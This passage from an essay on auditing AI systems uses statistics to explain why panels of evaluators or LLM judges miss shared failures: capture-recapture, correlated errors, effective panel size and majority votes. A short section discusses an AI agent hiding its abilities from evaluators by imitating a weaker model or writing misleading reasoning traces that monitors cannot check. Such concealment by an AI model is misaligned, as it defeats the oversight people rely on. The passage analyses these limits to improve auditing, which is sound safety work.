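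Suppose a failure mode appears λ times on average in a sample of this size, where λ varies from mode to mode. For rare modes, the chances of seeing it zero, one and two times are about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and ½λ²e^(−λ). Adding these up over all modes gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂, the numbers of modes seen zero, one and two times. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, these expected values satisfy f₁² ≤ 2f₀f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁² / (2f₂). It equals this minimum only if all modes are equally common. When some modes are much rarer than others, the true number of unseen modes is higher, possibly far higher.

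The same formula works for a panel if f₁ is the number of failures that exactly one evaluator found and f₂ is the number that exactly two found. For a small panel of k evaluators, the result is multiplied by (k − 1)/k. A and B found 12 failures in common and 30 that only one of them found, so the estimate is ½ × 30² / (2 × 12), or about 19 missed failures, close to the 18 from capture-recapture.

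*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied both estimates to fuzz testing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs another program on millions of automatically generated inputs. A fuzzer may never cause a crash, which leaves no failures to count. Böhme therefore treats each path through the program's code as a species and counts the paths that only one or two inputs have taken. An unseen crash would count as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes one is at most the chance that it reveals any new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends the Good-Turing estimate for this purpose when testing has exposed no errors.

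In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer tested an image-processing library for a week without causing a crash. The estimates after 12 and 24 hours were as follows.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 |
| Paths taken by one input | 447 | 95 |
| Paths taken by two inputs | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
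| Chao's estimate of all paths | about 6,370 | about 5,200 |

After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was probably almost 1,000 too high, and the 24-hour estimate was about 200 too low. Chao's formula gives a lower bound only on average and for random samples, but this fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new paths. Across six programs, Böhme found that the estimates had reasonably little bias and improved as testing went on.

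Böhme notes that these conclusions hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. A path that needs other inputs is missing from the estimated total, just as the 40 invisible failures are missing from the capture-recapture estimate. The frequencies also reflect the fuzzer's inputs rather than users' inputs. Similarly, if few of a red team's latest findings are new, the team may have nearly exhausted its own methods, but a user or attacker with different habits may still find new failures easily.

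### What agreement and overlap can establish

When evaluators are not independent, the overlap of their findings can still provide a lower bound on the number of failures they missed. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) study AI agents that select items for an expert, who judges only what at least one agent has selected. Their example is a hypothetical conference with 1,000 submissions, three AI reviewers and human experts who make the final decision. In an AI audit, the papers would correspond to the system's outputs, and the acceptable papers to the failures the evaluators are supposed to find.

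The reviewers nominate 200 papers, and the experts accept 120 of them. The question is how many of the other 800 are acceptable.

#### Agreement between reviewers

We can't answer this question from the reviewers' agreement, which doesn't even show that the nominated papers are good. Chang and Zhang consider agents that share a representation, meaning that they all judge an item by the same features. If an acceptable paper and a bad one look identical in those features, no panel of such agents can tell them apart. If 30% of the papers in a group of lookalikes are acceptable, the panel will be wrong about at least 30% of that group on average, however many agents vote. Chang and Zhang also prove that, without further assumptions, no statistic computed from the agents' verdicts can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one.

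*PROBE* (2026) compared bugs reported by AI coding agents with bugs that human maintainers had fixed. Findings reported by all ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna matched a fixed bug only 10.5% of the time, though this was a higher rate than any single run achieved. Some of the unmatched findings may have been real bugs that nobody had fixed. All the runs of another model, Muse Spark 1.3, together found 26.7% of the fixed bugs. Agreement among those runs could not have shown that they had missed the rest.

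#### A lower bound from the overlap

The experts' decisions show that 60% of the nominated papers are acceptable, but not what share of all acceptable papers the reviewers found. That share, the reviewers' recall, could be anywhere from 13% (120/920), if all of the other 800 papers are acceptable, to 100%, if none of them are.

Knowing who nominated which paper narrows this range. Each reviewer was alone in nominating 30 of the 120 accepted papers. Each of the three pairs nominated 6 that the third reviewer missed, and all three nominated the remaining 12. Among the papers that reviewer 3 missed, 30 were found only by reviewer 1, 30 only by reviewer 2 and 6 by both. The capture-recapture calculation gives

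30 × 30 / 6 = 150

missed papers. This is a minimum if the reviewers are positively dependent, which here means that among the acceptable papers reviewer 3 missed, a nomination by reviewer 1 makes a nomination by reviewer 2 no less likely. Recall is then at most 120/270, or 44%. The condition holds, for example, if some papers are easier for everyone to recognise and the reviewers otherwise make independent errors. It can fail if the reviewers specialise in different subjects.

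Looking only at the papers that reviewer 3 missed raises the estimated number of missing papers from 42 to 150. The lower estimate comes from comparing reviewers 1 and 2 over all the accepted papers. They found 54 each, with 18 in common, which gives an estimated total of 162. This comparison includes many papers that were easy for all three reviewers to find, and these inflate the overlap.

Under positive dependence, the 18 missed failures in the example of A and B are also a minimum rather than a best guess. The overlap can't provide a maximum, because the three reviewers would have made the same nominations even if another 500 acceptable papers had been invisible to all of them.

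#### A fourth reviewer or a random sample

Chang and Zhang then suppose that the conference can get 200 more expert reviews. One option is to add a fourth AI reviewer and have the experts read its new nominations. If the fourth reviewer is interchangeable with the others, it will add at most 30 acceptable papers on average. The third reviewer found 30 acceptable papers that reviewers 1 and 2 had both missed, so the fourth should also find 30 of the papers they missed, on average. Only those that reviewer 3 missed as well would be new. In general, the limit is the number of acceptable papers that only one reviewer found, divided by the number of reviewers, which here is 90/3. A different kind of reviewer could add more than 30.

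The other option is for the experts to read a random sample of the 800 papers that nobody nominated. With a sample of 192, they can estimate the number of missed papers to within 50, with 95% confidence. This requires no assumption about the reviewers, and the sample doesn't have to be larger if there are more reviewers. If at least 150 acceptable papers are missing, the sample will contain at least 192 × 150/800 = 36 of them on average, more than the fourth reviewer could add. But reading the sample uses almost the whole budget, while the fourth reviewer might nominate far fewer new papers for the experts to read.

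The random sample works so well in this example because missed papers make up at least 19% of the 800. AI failures are often much rarer. If one unflagged output in 10,000 contains a failure, a sample of 192 has about a 2% chance of including one. A random sample also can't reveal the expert's own blind spots, only the reviewers', because Chang and Zhang define an acceptable paper as one the expert would accept.

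### Usability testing as a test case

Researchers who look for flaws in user interfaces have long argued over how many evaluators are enough. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, used data from eleven studies, in which evaluators either watched people use an interface or inspected it themselves. They modelled the number of problems found by i evaluators or test users as

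Found(i) = N × (1 − (1 − λ)^i)

where N is the total number of problems and λ is the chance that one evaluator finds an average problem. This is the baseline formula with q = 1 − λ. The average λ was 0.31, which implies that five evaluators find about 84% of the problems. Nielsen and Landauer also showed how to estimate λ and N from the first few evaluations. For A and B, their method gives a total of 61, almost the same as capture-recapture.

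The curve fitted the data closely, but it treats all problems as equally easy to find. In one study, 15 users of an office system encountered 145 problems, and the fitted curve put the total at 166. With the fitted λ of 0.12, about 50 problems should have come up for exactly one user, but 76 did. This suggests that more problems were hard to find than the curve allows for. Nielsen and Landauer suspected that the test had missed some problems and that the model generally underestimated the total slightly.

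#### Disagreement between evaluators

Later studies found that evaluators often report very different problems. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same video recordings of users. Of the 93 problems reported, only 20% were found by all four evaluators, and 46% were found by just one. Chang and Zhang's limit implies that a fifth interchangeable evaluator would have added at most about 11 problems on average.

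Hertzum and Jacobsen's review of eleven studies, *The evaluator effect* (2003), reports that average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Agreement is the number of problems both evaluators found divided by the number that at least one found, which for A and B is 12/42, or 29%. If two equally skilled evaluators worked independently and all problems were equally easy to find, 5% agreement would mean that each found about 10% of the problems, and 65% would mean about 79%. If the evaluators tended to find the same problems, the true percentages would be lower.

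Some of the disagreement between evaluators may come from how their reports are matched rather than from which problems they found. Hornbæk and Frøkjær asked 50 novice evaluators, working individually and in teams, and 10 experts to decide which reports described the same problem. All three approaches led to similar overall levels of agreement but differed fundamentally on which problems matched. Hornbæk and Frøkjær concluded that one shouldn't assume a correct matching exists. MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, a later comparison of studies of evaluator disagreement, found only one that explained its method for matching reports.

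#### Why the discovery curve is too optimistic

When some failures are harder to find than others, the curve based on the average λ rises too fast, because repeated finds of the easy failures raise the average without adding to the list. In the earlier example with 30 easy failures and 30 hard ones, each evaluator finds 45% of the failures on average, so the curve predicts that five evaluators will find 57 of the 60. They actually find about 42 on average, including almost all the easy ones but only about 12 of the hard ones.

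The difference can be just as large in real data. In 17 independent inspections of an interface, evaluators found 88 problems, 41 of them only once. A model that assumes all problems are equally hard to find implies that about 8 remained and that 11 inspections are enough to find 80% of the total. A model in which difficulty varies fits the counts better, and it implies that 74 remained and that finding 80% takes 56 inspections. The 90% confidence interval for the number of inspections is 37 to 165, so after 17 inspections a manager would still not know whether to plan another 20 or nearly 150.

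## How shared blind spots limit a panel

Evaluators who work separately can still miss the same failures, because some failures are hard for everyone to find. The mathematics comes from attempts to build reliable software out of several unreliable programs. Separate teams each write a version of the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. Engineers had hoped the versions would fail independently, as hardware parts do when they wear out. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that separately written programs fail independently only if every input is equally likely to make a program fail.

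### Why evaluators miss the same failures without any contact

The same proof works for evaluators. The difficulty function gives, for each failure, the chance θ that an evaluator drawn at random misses it. Two evaluators who work separately both miss that failure with probability θ × θ. The average over all failures is

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average miss probability, and Var(θ) is the variance of θ, which measures how much failures vary in difficulty. The first term is the baseline formula's prediction. The variance is never negative, so the baseline formula is too optimistic unless all failures are equally hard.

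In the earlier system, each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing each of the 30 easy failures and a 90% chance of missing each of the 30 hard ones. The average is 55%, so the baseline formula predicts that two evaluators both miss 30.25% of the failures. The variance in miss rates between failures adds 12.25 percentage points, so the true figure is 42.5%, even though the evaluators don't influence each other. If the first evaluator misses a failure, there is an 82% chance that it is one of the hard ones, so the second evaluator's chance of missing it rises from 55% to 77%.

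If θ is the chance that one evaluator misses a given failure, the chance that all k evaluators miss a failure is the average of θ^k across failures, E[θ^k]. This is higher than E[θ]^k when some failures are harder to find than others, so five evaluators find only about 42 of these 60 failures instead of the 57 calculated from the average miss rate.

The baseline formula can be wrong even when failure rates are low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, almost 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. A majority-vote system would need five programs to bring its failure probability below one in a billion if failures were independent, but it needs 17 because some inputs are harder than others.

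These results are averages over evaluators drawn at random. Two particular evaluators may, by chance, have no misses in common. An auditor who has already hired a panel therefore has to measure how much its members' misses overlap, rather than calculate it from the formula.

### Evaluators who use different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams develop by different methods. For evaluators, this means that method A has one difficulty function, θ_A, and method B has another, θ_B. One evaluator of each kind will both miss a failure with probability

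E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

With two different methods, the covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if failures that are hard for one method to catch tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, a pair that uses both methods can do better than two evaluators with independent misses.

Suppose that in the system with 60 failures, the 30 that are hard for method A are easy for method B, and vice versa. If one evaluator uses each method, every failure has a 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% chance of escaping both. Each evaluator still misses 55% of the failures on average, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 30.25%. The difference of −12.25 percentage points is the covariance of their misses. If both evaluators used method A, they would both miss 42.5% of the failures on average.

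An auditor can't assume that the covariance is negative. In their review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) see no way to justify that assumption in a real application, where nobody has a large sample of programs from each method. They expect the covariance to usually be positive, though smaller than the variance from repeating one method.

#### An experiment on railway software

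The same theory covers methods for finding faults in a single program, which is closer to an audit. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied it to an experiment with computer science students. Of these students, 27 had learned to check code by reading it and 36 had learned to test how a program behaves. They examined two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults.

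The two methods had very different blind spots. Checkers missed one fault 78% of the time, while testers missed it 19% of the time. For another fault, the rates were 15% for checkers and 94% for testers. Littlewood and colleagues used the miss rates for each fault to calculate what share of the faults both members of different pairs would miss.

| Pair | Program 1 | Program 2 | Both programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
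| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% | 20.6% |

The testers missed 48% of the faults on average, while the checkers missed 43%. A checker would still gain more from working with a tester than with a second checker, even on the first program, where the covariance was slightly positive.

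The advantage of mixing checkers and testers grows with the size of the panel. At the same miss rates, four checkers would miss 11.4% of the faults, four testers 17.7%, and two of each 4.7%. These figures are rough because each miss rate comes from a few dozen students.

#### When mixing helps

A short piece of algebra shows why mixing is usually a good choice for an auditor who doesn't know which method is better. Multiplying out (θ_A − θ_B)² and rearranging gives

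E[θ_A θ_B] = ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) − ½E[(θ_A − θ_B)²]

The first part is the average result of the two single-method pairs, and the second is never negative, so a mixed pair never does worse than that average. In the railway data, the average is 27.5%, and the difference between the methods lowers it by 8.6 percentage points. If an auditor would otherwise pick one method at random and use it twice, using one of each is at least as good on average, so in this case a different evaluator does make up for some missing knowledge.

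Littlewood and colleagues measure how diverse two methods are by E[(θ_A − θ_B)²]. They conclude that it is best to use all the available methods and spread the work as evenly as possible. With three methods and five evaluators, for example, a split of two, two and one beats a split of three, one and one. The proof requires the methods to be interchangeable in effectiveness, both alone and in repeated or mixed use. They suggest adjusting the effort to approximate this condition, for instance by giving the testers more time.

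Without that condition, using the better method twice can miss fewer faults than using two different methods. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this by dividing the railway faults into two types. Checkers missed 70% of the faults involving train routes over track sections and 33% of the others, while testers missed 29% and 55%. In a new program with equal numbers of each type, two testers would miss 19.2% of the faults, and a checker and a tester would miss 19.4%, even though the covariance between the two methods' miss rates is negative.

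This example probably overstates how well the two testers do, because the calculation treats all faults of one type as equally hard. For the original programs, it gives 24.5% for two testers instead of the correct 30.6%, though its figure for a mixed pair is almost exactly right. Fault types are still useful to an auditor, who may have a fair idea of which types a new system contains long before knowing any individual fault.

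All these results also hold if each fault is weighted by how often it causes failures in use, but the best mixture may be different. A method that finds many rare faults can do well when all faults count equally but hardly improve reliability.

### Failures that every evaluator misses

Some failures may have θ = 1, which means that no evaluator of the kind on the panel can find them. If these make up a share g of all failures, and the panel misses each of the others with an average probability of h, it misses in total

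g + (1 − g) × h

More evaluators can reduce h to zero, but the total never falls below g. This is the common-cause floor.

A shared blind spot changes the result of the 1,000-cell search, where 16 uninformed evaluators who divided the cells could match an informed auditor's 80% chance of success. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the failure is in 250 cells that nobody tests, perhaps because every evaluator writes in English. Fifteen evaluators can test all the other cells and succeed 75% of the time. A sixteenth would have no cells left to test, so no panel with this blind spot can reach 80%.

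Components that evaluators share with one another or with the system under audit can set a floor on how often the whole panel misses a fault. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* uses a model from reliability engineering in which each shared component, such as the underlying AI model, its training data or its tools, has some chance of making every evaluator miss a given fault. If there are two such components, and each independently causes a common miss 10% of the time, the floor is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. Replacing one of them would lower the floor to 10%.

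An evaluator who shares none of these components can lower the floor by finding faults that the rest of the panel misses. If the panel misses at least 20% of faults and the new evaluator misses 30% of those, the floor falls to 6%. However, removing shared components doesn't make misses independent. According to the paper, reviewers with nothing in common still find the same inputs hard.

### Two panels with the same correlation

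A small panel will probably miss both a failure that evaluators can never find and one that they almost never find, but a large enough panel can find the second. Consider three systems whose failures a single evaluator misses 30% of the time on average.

In the first case, all failures are equally hard to catch, and evaluators miss them independently. In the second, 20% of the failures are invisible to everyone, and each evaluator misses the rest 12.5% of the time, so each evaluator again misses 30% overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125).

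In the third, difficulty varies continuously, following a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. With parameters 0.214 and 0.5, the curve is high at both ends. For about half of the failures, an evaluator has less than a 10% chance of missing each one. The chance is above 90% for 11% of failures and above 99% for about 3%, but no failure is certain to be missed.

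The chance that a failure escapes the whole panel is then as follows.

| Evaluators | Independent misses | 20% invisible | Beta-distributed difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20.0% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20.0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 20.0% | 3.0% |

With invisible failures, three evaluators catch almost as many failures as any larger panel could, so money spent on more evaluators is largely wasted. With the Beta distribution, each added evaluator reduces the share of missed failures, but slowly. In large panels, halving that share takes about four times as many evaluators, and getting it below 1% takes roughly 900.

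An auditor who measures how strongly evaluators' misses are correlated can't tell the last two systems apart. If m is the average miss probability, the correlation between two evaluators' misses is

c = Var(θ) / (m(1 − m))

The correlation c between two evaluators' misses is 0 if misses are independent and 1 if all evaluators miss exactly the same failures. In both of these systems, the variance is 0.1225, so c = 0.1225/0.21, or 0.583. Their figures therefore agree for two evaluators, but they differ for every larger number. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) mentions a similar result by Chen, that the correlation between pairs of AI models in a group doesn't determine how often all of them fail together.

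#### What the correlation can rule out

The correlation does set a maximum for the floor. Suppose a share g of the failures is invisible. The remaining failures must account for the rest of the average, 0.3 − g, and for the rest of the average square, 0.2125 − g. Since an average square can't be smaller than the square of the average, g can be at most 0.2. In general, the maximum is

Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + (1 − m)²)

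A correlation of 0.583 and a miss rate of 30% are therefore compatible with any floor from 0% to 20%. A larger panel can lower that upper limit, but no finite panel can prove that the floor is zero. The floor can't exceed the share of failures that the whole panel misses, so if all five evaluators on a panel miss the same 13.4% of failures, the floor is at most 13.4%.

To use any of these limits, the auditor needs the miss rate over all failures, including those nobody found. The auditor can estimate it by planting known failures in the system, as in the railway experiment, and recording who finds them. But people can only plant failures they have thought of. If real systems also fail in ways nobody would think of, the estimated miss rate will be too low, and the results may show no floor at all.

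### The effective number of evaluators

Correlation matters in a different way when a panel averages scores. Suppose each of n judges has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation c. The variance of the average error is the sum of all n variances and all n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

(nσ² + n(n − 1)cσ²) / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

With independent errors, N judges would have an average error with variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of evaluators:

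N = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Five judges with a correlation of 0.583 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.583), or about 1.5, independent judges. As the panel grows, this effective number approaches 1/0.583, so even a thousand such judges are equivalent to no more than about 1.7 independent ones.

The effective number of evaluators doesn't give the chance that at least one searcher finds a failure. With an effective number of 1.5, five searchers would be expected to miss 0.3^1.5, or 16.4%, of the failures, but they miss 20.0% in the first system above and 13.4% in the second. For an unlimited panel, the effective number is 1.7 and the predicted miss rate is 12.7%, but the actual rate stays at 20% in the first system and falls towards zero in the second. An auditor therefore can't tell from the effective number whether to hire more searchers, who would find more failures only in the second system.

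#### Errors that don't show up as disagreement

The effective number is also hard to measure, because judges' scores alone don't reveal the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab divide the judges' errors into a part common to all of them and parts specific to each. Averaging reduces only the specific parts, which are also the only parts that make judges disagree.

Like the verdicts that Chang and Zhang studied, judges' scores can't show whether a consensus is right without further assumptions. For example, if every judge adds a point for a confident tone, the scores are the same as they would be if confident answers really were a point better.

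The auditor needs an outside reference, such as the verdict of a stronger judge, to measure the judges' errors, but the reference's own errors distort the measurement. Suppose five judges have independent errors with variance 1, and the reference has an independent error with variance 0.5. Because every comparison includes the reference's error, the judges appear to have a correlation of 0.33 and an effective number of 2.1 instead of 5. Afrin and Shihab show that using two references removes this distortion if the references' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The auditor measures the judges' errors against each reference and calculates the covariances between the two sets of measurements. Two closely related language models would be poor references because their errors are unlikely to be independent.

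Shared errors cause more harm when somebody selects answers by the panel's score. A developer who generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest average score is likely to keep one that the panel overrates. If judges have no general bias and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, Afrin and Shihab's bound limits the average overrating of the chosen answer to 1.4 points for five independent judges. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.583, the limit is 2.5 points. The limit also rises slowly with the number of answers to choose from.

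### Majority votes

According to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a majority of independent voters who are each right more than half the time becomes almost infallible as their number grows. This fails if some questions mislead most voters. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, as a panel grows, its majority ends up wrong on every item that more than half of the judges get wrong, and on half of the items that exactly half get wrong.

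The three earlier systems show how much this differs from a search. Suppose θ is now the chance that a judge wrongly passes a harmful output.

| | Independent errors | 20% invisible | Beta-distributed difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five judges wrong | 0.24% | 20.0% | 13.4% |
| Majority of five wrong | 16.3% | 21.3% | 28.8% |
| All judges wrong, unlimited panel | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Majority wrong, unlimited panel | 0% | 20% | 28% |

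Of the two correlated cases, the Beta-distributed one is better for a search but worse for a vote. About 28% of the outputs mislead more than half of the judges, and a large panel's vote gets all of these wrong. A vote among any number of these judges is therefore hardly better than a single judge, who is wrong 30% of the time. A search can still succeed on the outputs that mislead most judges, because it needs only one judge who is not misled.

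The effective number of judges is 1.5 in both correlated cases, but their majorities are wrong 21.3% and 28.8% of the time. The effective number measures how much the share of votes varies around its average. It is a reasonable warning about a vote, but calculating the majority's error rate requires the whole difficulty function.

Adding judges to a majority vote can even make it less accurate. Suppose judges are wrong 20% of the time on nine tenths of outputs and 60% of the time on the remaining, harder tenth. A single judge is wrong 24% of the time, and a panel of 15 is wrong only about 8% of the time. A panel of 101 is wrong almost 10% of the time, because its majority is wrong on nearly all of the harder outputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, seven programs do better than any larger number.

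#### When diversity harms a vote

The advice to mix methods is safe only if one success is enough. Littlewood and colleagues warned in a 2001 review that when two out of three have to be right, three different methods can do worse than three uses of one method, even if all the methods are equally good on their own.

For example, suppose there are six equally common kinds of harmful output. Judge A always misses kinds 1 and 2, judge B misses 1 and 3, and judge C misses 2 and 3, so each judge misses a third of the harmful outputs. A majority vote of the three misses kinds 1, 2 and 3, which make up half of the harmful outputs, while three copies of judge A would miss only a third.

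If the same three judges are used to search for failures, at least one of them will catch each kind. An auditor with such a panel should look again whenever any judge objects, rather than count votes, provided that false alarms are rare enough to check. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mixture in a two-out-of-three vote without relying on conditions that nobody can verify in practice.

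### When a second observer adds anything

The models so far predict how much another evaluator helps if the difficulty function is known. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) asks a more basic question, whether another observer could contribute anything at all. The theory sorts all possible situations into groups, where an observer can't tell apart the situations within a group and so must reach the same conclusion about each of them. Mathematicians call this division a partition.

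Several observers together can tell two situations apart if at least one of them can. This implies Mahran's criterion, that an additional observer adds to what the panel can distinguish only if they can tell apart two situations that look identical to everyone already on it. An observer who draws the same distinctions as an existing member therefore adds nothing to what the panel can distinguish.

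Suppose two people monitor a pharmacy chatbot's advice. One sees only the recommended dose, and the other sees only the customer's age. A high dose is dangerous for children but harmless for adults. The first person doesn't know whether a high dose is for a child, and the second doesn't know whether a child's dose is high. Together they can identify every case where the chatbot recommends a high dose for a child. A third person who also sees only the dose wouldn't help them catch any more of these cases, however experienced that person is.

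The panel works only if it correctly combines what its members see. If the first person objects to every high dose and the second to every child, the dangerous cases are exactly those where both object. But if each objects only when certain of a danger, neither ever will, because a high dose may be for an adult and a child may be getting a low dose. An auditor who collects only verdicts may therefore miss dangers that the members of a diverse panel could find by pooling what they see.

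Mahran's theory doesn't cover luck or lapses of attention, so in it an identical second observer never helps. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a second evaluator of the same kind usually finds some failures that the first missed by chance. Mahran's criterion is therefore best read as a test for the floor. A failure has θ = 1 if nobody on the panel can tell it from acceptable behaviour. If somebody can, the panel could find the failure, but that person may still overlook it.

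#### Systems that hide what they can do

The theory also covers systems that try to mislead their evaluators. Suppose an AI agent can write anything in its reasoning trace but can't influence the system log. If an evaluator checks the trace against the log, the agent can hide only differences that the log doesn't record. Adding a second evaluator who reads the same trace doesn't change this, but adding one who reads another record that the agent can't alter may reduce what the agent can hide.

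A panel that judges only by behaviour cannot detect some kinds of concealment. A model that can draw every distinction a weaker model draws could in principle answer exactly as the weaker one would. Its answers would then contain no sign of its extra ability, so all behavioural evaluators would share this blind spot, whatever their number, skill or methods. Mahran proves that such answers exist, but not that a real model could work them out, and evaluators might detect an imperfect imitation.

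Evaluators who examine a model's internal workings have another source of information, but they too can miss distinctions the model makes between inputs. If a probe, which is a tool that reads some feature from a model's internal state, gives the same reading for two inputs, the model may still distinguish them in a way the probe doesn't detect.

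## Experiments on how often evaluators miss the same failures

Only experiments can measure how much shared blind spots weaken a panel of evaluators. Some experimenters give several evaluators a task with a known answer and count how often they all get it wrong. Others record only how often the evaluators agree, or how much they find.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

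Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 0.07% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

Supporters of multiversion programming, including Algirdas Avižienis at UCLA, objected that the students had not followed a proper development method and that 200 tests were too few to remove mistakes a professional team would have caught. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had not claimed that several versions are no better than one. The objection is a good reason not to apply the factor of ten to professional software, but someone would still have to show that versions written by professional teams fail independently.

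A later analysis of the faults by Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson is more useful to an auditor than the factor. Some programmers had made the same logical error, while others had made different errors in different parts of the program, but their programs still failed on the same unusual inputs. The three researchers doubted that using different programming languages would have helped much.

The experiment used programs that compute answers, so it didn't test finding or judging failures. It also couldn't detect a mistake that every version shared with the reference program.

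### The same wrong answers from different companies

Language models often make the same mistake even when different companies built them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to 12,032 harder ones. When both models in a pair got a question in the first set wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second set, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

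Whether two models shared a developer made little difference. On the first set, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

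This measure doesn't show how often two models are wrong at the same time. If both models were wrong on only one question in 10,000, they would still score 100% if their wrong answers matched. The measure is most relevant to judging, because a judge that would have made the same mistake as the system will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason.

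They also simulated hiring, which resembles a search in that one success is enough. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so this result measures how much the models agreed, not how often they made the same mistakes.

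*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure how much more often two models agreed than independent models with the same accuracies would. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If two other models with the same accuracy match in this way on 91%, they show half of the possible additional agreement and score 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models prefer and how confident they are.

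All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a more accurate Llama model as 67% correct. Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. An auditor who replaces an old judge with a more capable one may therefore get fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be more like those of the system under audit.

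### Nine judges worth two votes

The value of a panel depends on how often its members are wrong on the same cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

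The judges were wrong about 32% of the time on average, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of evaluators, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although an auditor would need the correct answers to know which judge was best.

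All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those, so on 29 items they all gave the same wrong answer. An auditor who looked only at disputed items would miss these 29. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

Kohli's figures also help distinguish the two kinds of correlated panel described earlier. If the correlation came entirely from items that every judge is certain to get wrong, those items would make up about 16% of the total, but all nine judges were wrong on only 5.1%. A Beta distribution of difficulty with the same average error and correlation predicts that all nine will be wrong on 4.7% of items and right on 28.8%, close to the observed 5.1% and 29.0%. The data fit a continuous range of difficulty well, in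 which case adding judges would slowly reduce the share that everyone misses. They don't rule out a small share that adding judges would never reduce, which could be as high as 5.1% for these judges and items.

Other panels have similar effective sizes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied ten judges with publicly available weights.

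| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number | Limit for an unlimited panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

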